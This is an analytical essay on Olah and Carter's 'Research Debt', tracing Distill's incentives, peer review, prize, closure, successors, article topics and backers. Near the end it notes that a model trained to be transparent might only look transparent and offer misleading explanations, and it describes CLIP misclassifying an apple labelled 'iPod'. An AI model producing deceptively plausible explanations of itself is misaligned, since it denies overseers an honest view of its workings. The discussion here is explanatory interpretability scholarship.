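This weakens the case for digesting every idea, but it doesn't refute Olah and Carter, who accept that new ideas start out rough. An engineer who wants a faster training method may do better to try ten variations than to spend the same months explaining one. The explanation is more useful when people need to know where a method will fail, since they can't learn that from the cases they have tried.

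### Proofs that nobody has digested

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 197 days. A version posted five days later has 76,000 lines, and reading it at the same rate would take 21 hours. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate computer checks and confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*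 (2026).

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) draws on Thurston's essay to ask how to make a language model's gut feeling for proofs reliable. If a model can write a proof out in full, Lean can check it. In 1993 Thurston considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. They are no longer out of reach, but his remarks about the four-colour theorem also apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's check establishes that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Cutting more than 99% of the proof's lines surely makes it easier to find out why, but a short proof can also be baffling.

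The committee for the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now asks for a video in which an author explains the work. This fits Olah and Carter's remark that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it. But a good explanation doesn't prove that the author understands the work, because an author could read out a script that an AI system wrote, so live questions would be a harder test.

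AI systems might be able to do the distilling. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) proposes tools that would translate technical research into more accessible forms. Olah and Carter objected that non-experts lack the understanding and creativity that distilling requires. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" of the proof. That makes the objection difficult to apply to Claude, although proving something and explaining it well are different skills.

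In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to translate a written proof into Lean and link the two. In the proof that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is always a perfect square, for example, a reader can choose a value for n and see every step worked out for it, or click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and a chatbot. When they then answered questions from memory, their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness on the theorems they had studied with the tool and 1.67 on those they had studied with the chatbot. They were no better at putting the steps of a scrambled proof back in order after studying with the tool.

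The result is promising for a small study, but the proofs were short undergraduate ones that people already understood, and for some of them the researchers had to revise their instructions to the AI several times. A new idea that nobody has digested would be a much harder test. The people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments also discovered the gaps in their understanding by writing explanations themselves. A researcher who asks an AI system for an explanation will miss that chance, even if readers get a better text.

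## The incentive argument: whether a journal could make explanation count

If explaining an idea saves readers so much time, and often shows authors what they have missed, it is odd that researchers do so little of it. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argue that many would like to do more, but the main problem is that explaining takes time away from producing new results, which is what researchers get credit for. They also considered whether some researchers want their work to look difficult, especially if it is dull or hard to reproduce, or if they have rivals they would rather not help. They thought few good researchers were like that, although Olah, who wrote most of the essay, allowed that he might not be cynical enough. They also doubted that researchers dislike explaining.

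Someone who wants to specialise in explaining research has no career path, nowhere to train and hardly any role models. Olah and Carter wanted "research distiller" to become a recognised role, like theoretician or research engineer. People who made something unconventional, such as an interactive diagram, often had to write an ordinary paper about it for it to count. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, Distill's about page, calls these "proxy papers" and criticises them for multiplying effort and dividing attention.

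Olah was partly describing himself. When Distill launched, he admitted to being very insecure about his work. He thought his main contribution was that he could draw and also understood machine learning. He was best at explaining other people's discoveries, and in a field called research it was hard not to see that as second-rate. About a year earlier, he had begun to worry that he was failing to do the best work he could, and he developed the idea of research debt in response. He then found, by talking to other people, that some of them had the same insecurities and felt the same pressure to work on something else.

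An idea can be correct even if someone thought of it to justify their own work. But the people who talked to Olah about this probably liked explaining things, so the conversations don't show how many such people there are. His own career is also an awkward example because, as he acknowledged, informal support for his explanations had helped him a great deal. He thought there were excellent jobs for people who were already excellent explainers, but nobody advertised them, and a student who aimed for one was taking a big gamble. On this account, the field did reward explanation, but only late and unpredictably.

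### A journal, a prize and a template

Olah and Carter started three things to improve the odds, including the journal Distill, which was meant to give people credit for explaining research. Its editors registered it with the Library of Congress and with CrossRef, which publishers use to give articles permanent identifiers, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar. The editors rejected anything substantially similar to a formal publication elsewhere, because they didn't want people to think of a Distill article as the blog post that accompanies the real paper. They also offered authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, since a blog's owner tends to get most of the credit for what appears there.

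The prize would draw attention to outstanding explanations, whether or not they had appeared in the journal. The third part of the plan was free software, including a template that gave a web article its layout and standard academic features. The journal's editors would provide training by helping authors improve their articles. The plan did not create jobs, and Olah and Carter said that reliable employment and places to learn were still missing. They hoped these would come with time.

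Distill's reviewers judged whether an article significantly advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and was honest, including about its own weaknesses. Distill was unusual because a new perspective on known results could count as a significant advance. Sam Greydanus, who wrote the Distill article *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* with Olah, remarked in a commentary on it that it was difficult to publish a paper on neural networks without a table showing that the method beat all earlier ones.

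Distill's editors ran peer review on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track changes to it. An author put the article there and emailed the editors. Under the journal's final policy, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article was a plausible fit. Outside reviewers then took another one to three months and wrote their comments as GitHub "issues", the discussion threads programmers use to report bugs. Distill published the reviews of every article it published, and authors whose articles were rejected could choose whether to share theirs. Readers could open new issues after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors might display it in the article's margin.

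Until August 2018 the editors also helped authors redesign their diagrams and rewrite their text. The editors knew most researchers lacked the design skills for the kind of article they wanted.

### Two years of results

In August 2018, Distill's editors reported that the journal had published 12 papers, a count that seems to include *Research Debt* itself. More than a million people had read them, with 2.9 million views in all. The papers averaged 23 citations in Google Scholar, which the editors said would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. They called this comparison somewhat unfair, since publishing very little makes it easier to publish only influential work. With 12 papers, one or two heavily cited ones can also pull up the average. Citations show that researchers used the articles, but the journal's purpose was to get employers to reward the people who wrote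 them, and the editors gave no figures on whether employers did.

Distill's editors reported that they could spend 20 to 80 hours helping an author with an article, on top of a normal research job. By the reasoning in *Research Debt*, this was worthwhile. The papers averaged about 240,000 views each, so saving 1.2 seconds per view would make up for even 80 hours of editing. But readers got the benefit while unpaid editors did the work, which was the same problem the journal existed to solve.

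By then the editors were badly overstretched, and some authors had been through a slow and indecisive review. The editors stopped promising to mentor authors and said they would judge each submission as it stood. They also hoped to recruit more editors and move cautiously into other disciplines.

If the incentive argument is right, a journal will bring in people who wanted to explain things but had no reward for it. Distill's list of publications gives this some support. Olah or Carter is an author of eight of the first 12 pieces, and both had been explaining things to the public long before they had a journal. Leaving out the hiatus notice, 18 pieces came after August 2018, and only five of them have either Olah or Carter as an author. (Two of the 18 are "threads", each a collection of several articles.) So other people did come forward, and more of them did so after the editors stopped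 promising to help. But the other 13 pieces took about three years to appear, which is a small number for one of the busiest fields in science.

### What happened to the prize

On its prize page, Distill promised awards of $10,000 each, every year from 2018, with decisions by the end of February. Olah and four other donors had put up $125,000, enough for a dozen winners. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was among the donors, handled the logistics.

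By August 2018 the editors had received 59 submissions but hadn't chosen a winner. Several submissions were lecture series many hours long, which the editors hadn't expected and had no good way to assess. They also blamed the delay on their own perfectionism, and said they would try to make the award by Thanksgiving. They seem never to have announced a winner, and none is listed on the prize page. The journal's about page still advertises the prizes, although it also says that Distill is on indefinite hiatus. The closing notice doesn't mention the prizes, and it is unclear what happened to the money.

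The 59 submissions are some of the better evidence for Olah and Carter's claim that many people want to explain research. The first prize was for work completed before 2018, so much of that work must have been under way before anyone knew there would be a prize. The project lacked people with time to read and watch all the submissions.

### The editors give up their theory

In Distill's closing notice of July 2021, drafted by Olah, Greydanus and two colleagues, the editors described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. They had believed that if a journal published explanations and interactive articles, their authors would get ordinary academic credit and more people would write such articles. "After four years, we no longer believe this theory of impact," they wrote.

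One reason was that publication in Distill made little difference to how institutions judged this kind of work. Liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones discounted it even in a peer-reviewed journal. A journal can only help authors whose employers would ignore an article on a personal website but count the same article in Distill. The editors had apparently met few such employers.

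This was their impression, and they offered no survey of hiring committees or record of how Distill's authors fared. They were also exhausted, which may have made them quick to decide that the project could never have worked. Still, they had given the theory years of unpaid effort and had good reason to want it to be true, so their verdict carries some weight. It applies to a new journal with about 30 publications, and an older or larger one might have had more influence on conservative departments.

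The other reason was that the editors now saw the work itself, rather than the lack of a venue, as the main obstacle, because it took a great deal of effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. Distill's guidelines warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours. Greydanus, who enjoyed the experience and recommended it, estimated that writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper.

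These figures suggest that the plan had a flaw from the start. At best, universities would have counted a Distill article as one paper. An author who could write two conference papers in the same time would still get less credit by choosing Distill, even if every hiring committee respected it. Some people saw this around the time of the launch. One junior academic, who thought the first articles gorgeous, said the time needed wasn't worth it and planned to discourage students from trying unless they were especially skilled and keen.

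Effort and credit are therefore less separate than the editors made them sound, because whether 100 hours is too much depends on what the author gets for it. Skill is more separate from credit. Oderinwale counts three specialists behind each Distill article: one in the subject, one in visualization and one in web development. More credit might persuade three such people to work together, but it wouldn't quickly give one person all three skills.

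### Mentors who also had to be judges

Distill's editors listed its real achievements as mentorship, the template, excellent articles by people involved in the project, and encouragement for authors. None of these requires a journal, and the editors had come to think that the journal format had also made their own work harder.

Mentoring suffered most. An editor might spend 50 hours helping an author with diagrams and prose and then have to decide whether to reject the result. Help on that scale often deserved co-authorship, and authors sometimes offered it, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. The help also came too late, because an article's foundations are already set by the time someone submits it. A good mentor would rather choose a few people with similar interests and start early than take whoever submits.

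The editors' own articles caused a similar problem. Few people had both the interest and the skills, so many of those who did were editors, and some critics saw their articles as self-promotion. The editors held back several articles that they thought readers would value. A rule that protects a journal's reputation was keeping explanations from the public, even though the project aimed to produce more of them.

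Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals, such as wanting to support authors while having to reject them, and partly on standards that nobody could meet. They had noticed much of this in 2018, when they complained of "paralyzing dual roles" and stopped promising mentorship. That change reduced the work, but each article still took a lot of it in 2021. Review had meanwhile become slow, much as it was at the journals Distill was supposed to improve on.

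### What the closure refutes

Distill's closure is good evidence against the remedy proposed in *Research Debt*. A small journal run by volunteers did not change what universities reward, and the shortage of distillers continued. The closure does not weaken Olah and Carter's claims about the harm bad explanations do, because those claims are about readers, and Distill had plenty of them.

The claim that explainers go without credit also holds up, and in one respect the closing notice strengthens it. If conservative institutions ignored even peer-reviewed explanations, the prejudice Olah and Carter complained of was real and harder to overcome than they had hoped. The editors had also seen credit motivate people on a small scale. Distill once published a discussion of a much-debated paper and presented six sets of comments as contributions in their own right. From discussions like this, the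 editors learned that reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude" more energy when the review mattered and others would see it as a scientific contribution.

The incentive argument does need a different emphasis. In 2017, Olah and Carter wrote as if many capable people were waiting for permission to explain research. Many may have been willing, but few could meet Distill's standard without a great deal of help, and prestige would not have given the editors more time to provide it.

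### What came after Distill

Nobody has revived the journal. The editors considered handing it over but preferred to preserve it as it was, to protect what they called its quirkiness. They also worried that Distill's existence might be discouraging others from starting something better. They recommended that most authors self-publish on one-off websites built with the Distill template, as the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already done.

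People have since adapted the template to make this easier. *The Distill Template* offers Distill's design for technical blogs on any subject. *Bringing paper to life*, which describes itself as "in the direct continuity of Distill", lets authors write in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, without knowing how to build a web page. Such tools save some of the 100 hours, but they don't help an author work out which diagram would make an idea clear, which is probably harder.

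The best-known continuation is at Anthropic, the AI company where Olah now works. Its researchers published the first paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021, five months after the hiatus began. The thread's index lists Distill's Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021, as the original. Both of Distill's founders have written for the new thread. They helped write a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) about job openings, so both eventually had a part in offering the "reliable sources of employment" that *Research Debt* had found missing, though the jobs were for people who study neural networks rather than people who explain them.

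The thread was still active in May 2026, and its regular updates have very different standards from Distill's. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors worried in 2018 that their high expectations might stop people from sharing early results. Self-publication solves that problem, but a company's website isn't the neutral ground that Olah wanted for authors from different institutions.

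Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR, 2026), which began taking submissions in March 2022, announced a web-based format in November 2025 that allows interactive figures and videos. Authors can now publish a Distill-style article in an established machine learning journal without being limited to a PDF. However, an author who spends 100 hours on the figures still gets credit for only one publication.

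In April 2025, Oderinwale reported that Distill had no successor and that academics were still too busy for work that didn't advance their careers. Oderinwale wants explanations to have permanent identifiers and better indexing so people can find and cite them. But Distill's articles had both, and its editors still concluded that conservative institutions didn't care. Oderinwale also proposes a collection of interactive diagrams that authors can reuse in their own papers. This looks more promising because it would reduce the work of making an explanation.

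The most direct new test of the incentive argument comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, by Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues, proposed that ICLR review and publish blog posts as well as papers. Like Olah and Carter, they argued that blogging about research brought little recognition, so it was mostly for people who were already well established or companies with teams of designers. They thought Distill had stayed niche because it had no connection with a big conference and because its elaborate diagrams were daunting for most authors. Posts in their track would carry the conference's name, and the track required plain Markdown to avoid the "100+ hours" in Distill's guidelines. At first, authors had to write about an earlier ICLR paper by somebody else, so the posts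 were meant to explain and criticize existing work.

The track began in 2022, when ICLR accepted 20 posts from just over 60 submissions. In 2025 it accepted 48 of 96, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, more than Distill published in five years. This suggests that Olah and Carter were right about how many people were willing to write explanations, and that Distill had required too much work from them. But the track offered more prestige than Distill as well as requiring less work, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. Not every post is an explanation, either, because by 2025 the organisers also accepted posts about failed ideas and the effects of AI on society.

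The track is still tiny compared with the research it is supposed to help people follow. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 58 blog post posters and 5,357 accepted papers, or one post for every 92 papers. In 2025, when the conference accepted 3,704 papers, there was one post for every 77. In its call for posts for 2026, the track's fifth year, ICLR still said that so few researchers write blog posts because the posts lack recognition. But the organisers have reused that wording since the original proposal, so it is weak evidence of what employers think now.

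## Explaining methods and explaining trained models: what Distill published

Research debt matters to AI safety only if researchers leave unexplained something people need to understand to prevent harm. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter describe harm to research itself and never mention AI safety. A good tutorial that clears this kind of debt helps anyone who learns from it, whether they want to make AI systems safer or only more powerful.

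### The safety passage on the about page

On Distill's about page, under the heading "Machine learning needs more transparency", the editors call for transparent techniques that people can "safely control". Their reason is that machine learning will fundamentally change how people and computers interact.

It is unconfirmed whether this passage was on the page on launch day, but the rest of the page suggests that it is old. All three of the page's interactive examples come from articles published in 2016, and a promise of what Distill "will provide" follows the passage. Editors writing in 2020 would have had much better examples of transparency. The passage therefore probably dates from around the launch, although someone could have added the word "safely" later.

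The passage is also ambiguous. A technique is a way of building or training models, so making one transparent would normally mean explaining it well. But the example next to the passage is the handwriting network whose internal values readers can watch, which is closer to interpretability. The editors may have meant both, or may not have thought about the difference.

### Momentum, fur and social scientists

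Someone who fully understands Goh's article could use momentum to train a classifier for medical scans and still not know whether it was responding to the tumour or to a mark on the film. *Feature Visualization* does tell readers about a particular model, for example that one neuron in GoogLeNet responds to fur. Its method came out of DeepDream, a 2015 Google project that produced psychedelic images and started a small art movement. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 Google blog post about later work, DeepDream showed what the network as a whole responded to, while the newer pictures showed what individual neurons do. A finding about what a neuron does can be useful for safety even if the people who made it were only curious.

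Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explicitly discussed safety but didn't examine the internals of any model. They argued that training AI to do what humans want requires studying humans, because people's biases, emotions and faulty reasoning affect what the AI learns from them. They proposed experiments in which people would play the AI's part, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge, because AI systems of the time could not yet argue about difficult questions in ordinary language.

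### Sorting the catalogue

Distill's guidelines divided articles into research, exposition, commentary and resources such as datasets. Goh's article was one of the examples of exposition, and *Research Debt* was the example of commentary. These categories separate new results from explanations of old ones, but they would put a new training method and a discovery about a neuron in the same category.

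The table sorts Distill's articles by subject. An article counts under "trained models" if it looks inside trained networks to see what they have learned, or is mainly about tools for doing so. It counts under "AI safety" if its title or one-line description on Distill's front page names that subject. Everything else goes under "methods and ideas", including *Research Debt*, the review of interactive articles, and a series on self-organising systems, in which grids of simple cells learn to grow into a picture or texture.

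The total of 43 comes from ML Anthology's yearly lists and excludes the two editorials. Like ML Anthology's *Distill 2020*, the table counts the introductions to two threads as separate papers.

| Year | Methods and ideas | Trained models | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3: attention, checkerboard patterns in generated images, t-SNE | 1: handwriting | 0 |
| 2017 | 3: research debt, momentum, a method for speech recognition | 2: feature visualization, interfaces built on trained models | 0 |
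| 2018 | 1: feature-wise transformations | 2: building blocks of interpretability, ways of generating images | 0 |
| 2019 | 4: Gaussian processes, receptive fields, generative adversarial networks, value learning | 3: activation atlas, memory in recurrent networks, adversarial examples | 1: social scientists |
| 2020 | 5: interactive articles, Bayesian optimization, self-organising systems (3) | 8: Circuits (5), a game-playing agent, the Grand Tour, attribution baselines | 0 |
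| 2021 | 4: graph networks (2), self-organising systems (2) | 6: Circuits (5), multimodal neurons | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 1 |

Four articles were hard to classify, and the table puts them under trained models because each shows readers at least some of what networks learn. One is the handwriting article, which Carter and Olah wrote with David Ha and Ian Johnson. They used a network so simple that it mostly produced gibberish, and tried out ways of visualizing what happens inside it. But their stated reason was about neural networks in general, that it is "tricky to understand why they behave the way they do".

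Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) is about tools for human thought, but the tools work by letting people manipulate the representations inside a trained model. The 2018 article on generating images was meant for artists as well as researchers. The fourth is a discussion of a paper on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people hardly notice but a classifier gets them wrong. The paper's argument was that classifiers are responding to real patterns in the data that people can't see. If all four go under methods and ideas, that column leads 24 to 18.

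### What the count can show

The table lists slightly more pieces on trained models than on methods and ideas because of the Circuits thread. In it, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out in detail how a single image classifier computes its answers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares interpretability to anatomy and most of the thread's work to studying "tiny little veins". The thread supplies ten of the 22 pieces on trained models. If each thread counts only once, as it does on Distill's front page, there are 16 pieces on methods and ideas and 13 on trained models.

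The journal's output changed over time. On launch day, three of its four articles were about methods, and the fourth was about the network that wrote gibberish. In 2020 and 2021, 14 of its 23 pieces were about trained models. Without Circuits, though, the count would have been four of 13, so the journal as a whole didn't shift its focus to interpretability.

Olah wrote or co-wrote 17 of the 22 pieces on trained models, but only four of the 20 on methods and ideas. Of the 21 pieces by other people, 16 are about methods and ideas. Those contributors mostly wanted to explain how something worked, while Olah increasingly used the journal to publish what he was finding out.

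At least one outsider noticed early that Distill's authors came from a small group. *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, a 2018 Scholarly Kitchen article by the publisher Kent Anderson, reported that 21 of the 26 authors up to June 2018 were Google employees, though the figure seems to count people again for each article they wrote. Anderson found the motive for starting the journal unclear. He wrote to the editors and an adviser to ask about it but got no reply.

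Counting subjects can't answer Anderson's question either. Someone might explain momentum because they believe engineers must understand training before they can make it safe, and someone else might study neurons out of curiosity. People can also have several reasons at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) gives three in a single sentence: confidence about how networks will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity. The first two clearly bear on safety, but the article's title and description don't mention safety, so an article like this counts only under trained models.

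Authors' own statements are better evidence of motive. In the commentary on *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus wrote that Distill met two needs, one of which was repaying research debt. Greydanus complained that researchers publish so quickly that many papers are badly written, soon out of date or wrong. The complaint is about the state of a science, and the article belongs with those that explain methods.

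Distill published only one article on AI safety in five years. If the founders had wanted a journal for AI safety research, they could have invited more of it, since their guidelines allowed invited articles and commentary on public policy. The low count is therefore decent evidence that Distill was not secretly a safety journal, though it is not evidence against Olah having hoped that interpretability would eventually make AI safer.

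### Findings that other people can check

The best argument for connecting exposition with safety is that a finding about a model protects nobody until other people can follow and check it. A hospital shouldn't withdraw a classifier just because one researcher says it relies on a mark on the film. Somebody else has to understand the reasoning well enough to look for mistakes. If the paper is too obscure for that, even a correct warning may do no good.

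One of Distill's last articles, from March 2021, reported a finding that is easy to check. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. They found neurons that responded to the same thing whether it appeared in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. This suggested that writing in a picture might override everything else in it. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Anyone with a copy of CLIP can repeat the test using household items.

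Clear writing matters even more for claims about networks in general, because many people have to test them. The post *Zoom In* recommends the Distill article that opened the Circuits work, and praises it for making specific, testable claims that a field could build on. One of these was that different networks learn similar features, which readers can test by training another network and examining its features.

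This argument justifies much less explaining than Distill did. A safety finding needs enough competent people to check it, perhaps a few dozen, and they will read the paper even if it is dull. It doesn't need a million readers or a hundred hours of work on diagrams. Some findings may also have to persuade regulators or the public, but both will mostly rely on what the checkers tell them.

Clarity also isn't enough to make a finding checkable. Outsiders can repeat the experiments on GoogLeNet and CLIP because both models are public. If a company clearly explains what it found inside a private model, readers can follow every step but can't test any of them.

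The argument also gives little support to most of the articles on methods. People who check findings about networks need to know how training works, but they can learn that from a textbook. An exception is the article on t-SNE by Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson. Researchers often use t-SNE, which draws data with hundreds of dimensions as a flat map, to look at the values inside a network. The article lets readers run it on simple data where the right answer is known. The maps can show clusters in pure noise, and the size of a cluster or its distance from another may mean nothing.

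In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues recorded how an image classifier responded to a million pictures and arranged the responses on a flat map, using a technique similar to t-SNE. They then divided the map into squares and, for each square, drew a picture of what the network was responding to. The result looks like an atlas of what the classifier has learned to recognize, with regions for animals, food and buildings. A reader who has played with the t-SNE article will be careful about what the distances between those regions mean, so a good explanation of the method helps them avoid mistakes about the trained model.

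### A clear picture can still be wrong

The main objection is that a picture of a model can be clear but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model does. Good design may then make the problem worse. The first picture of GoogLeNet's fur neuron, which looked like a dog's head, was easier to understand than the later ones. If Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had stopped there, their article would have been simpler but reached a false conclusion.

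In a Distill article of 2020, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed how much such pictures can depend on a choice that readers may never notice. They examined a method that colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's answer. The method compares the image with a baseline, often a completely black image. If x is a pixel's brightness, x′ its brightness in the baseline and f the classifier's score, the pixel's importance is

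(x − x′) × (the average of ∂f/∂x on the way from the baseline to the image)

A classifier could detect dark spots by looking at a single pixel x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If its score is f = 1 − x, then ∂f/∂x is always −1, and a black pixel gets the highest possible score. With a black baseline, that pixel's importance is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. With a white baseline, it is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. Changing only the baseline therefore makes the pixel appear either irrelevant or the only thing that mattered.

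Both calculations are correct. The first compares the pixel with one just like it, so there is no difference to explain. But a doctor who sees no colour on the dark spot will conclude that the classifier ignored it, and a better-drawn picture would only make the doctor more confident. The doctor needs to know what a baseline is to avoid this mistake, so the problem is again one of exposition.

A more reliable check is to change the model and see whether it behaves as one would expect from the picture. Jacob Hilton and colleagues did this in another 2020 Distill article, with an AI agent trained to play a simple video game. They identified the parts of its network that seemed to detect particular hazards, such as buzzsaws, and edited the network to make the agent blind to them. The edited agent ran into buzzsaws far more often. If they had misread the network, the edit would probably have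 had some other effect, or none. In the Circuits thread, Cammarata and colleagues went further and used what they had learned about curve-detecting neurons to build artificial versions by hand.

These checks worked on small parts of fairly simple networks, whose training didn't reward them for producing pictures that people would like. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, discusses training a model to be transparent, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Hubinger acknowledges that the model might only look transparent. A misleading explanation from such a model would be harder to catch than an honest but confusing one, because people who can't follow an explanation at least know that they haven't understood it.

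## What Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and the other backers said they were supporting

Four organisations announced their support for Distill when it launched on 20 March 2017: Google, OpenAI, DeepMind (which Google had bought in 2014) and YC Research (the non-profit research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator). Distill had only four articles that day, so they were supporting its plans more than its past work. None of them gave AI safety as a reason for their support.

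### Four announcements on one day

Founders Carter and Olah wrote Google's announcement. They argued that science is about human understanding as well as new results, and that the human part isn't "a minor side project". Machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences, but none dedicated to explanations and interactive diagrams. They blamed this partly on what those venues chose to focus on and partly on the PDF, which can't hold interactive diagrams. The announcement is good evidence of what the founders wanted but weaker evidence about Google, which let two employees publish their case on its research blog without adding any reasons of its own.

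Greg Brockman and Andrej Karpathy wrote OpenAI's announcement, which was three short paragraphs long. They described Distill as a journal "aimed at excellent communication of machine learning results", new or old, and picked out three of its articles. One explains t-SNE, a method for drawing flat maps of complicated data, and another explains why image generators leave checkerboard patterns. They recommended the third, on the handwriting network, as a way to "peek under the hood", which was the closest they came to mentioning interpretability.

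For DeepMind, Shakir Mohamed and Helen King made the more practical argument that clear communication helps to "drive forward the state-of-the art", because researchers can discuss new findings and build on them. By this reasoning, explanation speeds up the whole field, including work to make AI systems more capable and work to make them safer. Mohamed and King didn't single out any kind of research. They also praised people who take time to demystify obscure results, and finished with a line from the writing teacher William Zinsser about the common humanity of specialists and their readers.

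In the May 2017 Packt Hub article *Momentum works*, Xavier Bruhiere, a data engineer outside the project, hoped that Distill would help people push forward "faster and safer". Bruhiere called faster research a "beautiful side effect" of clearer communication, but didn't explain how Distill would make anything safer.

Michael Nielsen, who cared most about the medium, wrote YC Research's announcement. He described interactive articles as Distill's ideal and imagined that people might one day use an article to do their own exploratory research. He ended by saying that he hadn't touched on the ideas that excited him most, "especially connections to intelligence augmentation, and to humane AI".

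Nielsen's phrase "humane AI" is the closest any of the four announcements comes to safety, but he didn't define it. He probably meant AI that works with people and extends what they can do, though the phrase could also cover AI that does no harm. He paired it with intelligence augmentation, which means using computers to help people think, and nine months later he and Carter published a Distill article on using trained models in that way. Extending what people can do overlaps with safety, but a drawing tool that does this doesn't help prevent a wrong diagnosis.

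Four organisations leaving out safety may look like strong evidence that Distill had nothing to do with it. But the announcements weren't independent of each other. Carter and Olah had founded the journal, Brockman was giving money to its prize, and Karpathy, Mohamed and Nielsen were on its steering committee. They published on the same day and had presumably all heard the same pitch. Suppose that safety had been one of Distill's main purposes, and that any one backer had an even chance of leaving it out of a short post. If the four had written independently, the chance of all of them leaving it out would have been

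(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

If they all followed the founders' pitch, it would have been closer to 1/2.

Google and OpenAI were evidently willing to discuss AI accidents in public. Olah had announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on Google's research blog only nine months before Distill's launch, and OpenAI researchers had helped write the paper. Both organizations could therefore have mentioned safety when they backed Distill, if they had seen a link. The omission suggests that the founders did not present Distill to its backers as a safety project, but it is weaker evidence of what any of them privately hoped for.

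### Time, names and money

Google employed both founders, but it is hard to say how much of their time on Distill the company paid for. They edited Distill as volunteers. Writing the articles was different, since publishing is part of a research scientist's job, and most of the early authors worked at Google. Distill told authors to expect to spend 100 hours or more on an article, so the ten it had published by June 2018 would have taken at least 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. If Google paid for even half of that time, its contribution was substantial.

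The other organisations supplied members of the steering committee, which Carter and Olah described as a diverse group of leaders from machine learning and user interface design. Karpathy came from OpenAI, Mohamed from DeepMind and Nielsen from YC Research. Another member, Ian Goodfellow, invented generative adversarial networks, a way of training a model to produce realistic images. Packt Hub lists two members from outside machine learning: Mike Bostock, who created the D3 software for displaying data on web pages, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times, where Carter used to work. None of the six was known mainly for work on AI safety. Goodfellow came closest because he had studied slightly altered images that fool classifiers.

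Until August 2018, Distill's editors turned to the steering committee when they needed an outsider to handle a submission from someone they were too close to. They especially thanked Goodfellow for his patience with these requests. Under Distill's guidelines, anyone with a complaint about plagiarism or misconduct could also approach a committee member directly. But the editors took responsibility for what the journal published, so a seat on the committee gave OpenAI or DeepMind little control over it.

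The backers' names may have mattered more to the founders than any work the committee did. In an online discussion of the launch, people doubted that universities would ever count a Distill article as a publication. Distill's team replied that the largest industrial research groups supported it and that recognised leaders sat on its committee. They added that they had discussed Distill with 80 people in the previous three weeks, mostly academic researchers, and that the response had been extremely positive. A new journal has no reputation, and authors who need academic credit can't wait years for it to build one. Google, OpenAI and DeepMind could lend Distill theirs immediately, which helped a project that wanted explanation to be recognised as academic work.

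The backers' announced money went to the prize. Distill lists five donors to its $125,000 fund: Olah, Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Olah gave $25,000 of his own money. Open Philanthropy gave the same amount, according to its grant page, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. That leaves $75,000 from Brockman, Dean and DeepMind, or $25,000 each if they split it equally, but Distill doesn't list their individual amounts.

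DeepMind and Open Philanthropy gave as organisations, and the other three donors gave as individuals. Brockman co-founded OpenAI, and Dean led Google Brain and was the founders' boss. Their employers aren't on the list of donors, so it would be wrong to say that Google or OpenAI funded the prize.

| Backer | What it said it valued | People | Money for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Human understanding as part of science | Olah and Carter as editors, most early authors | None as a company; personal gifts from Olah ($25,000) and Dean |
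| OpenAI | Excellent communication of results | Karpathy on the steering committee | None as a company; personal gift from Brockman |
| DeepMind | Clear communication that advances the field | Mohamed on the steering committee | A gift from the company |
| YC Research | A new medium for research | Nielsen on the steering committee | None |
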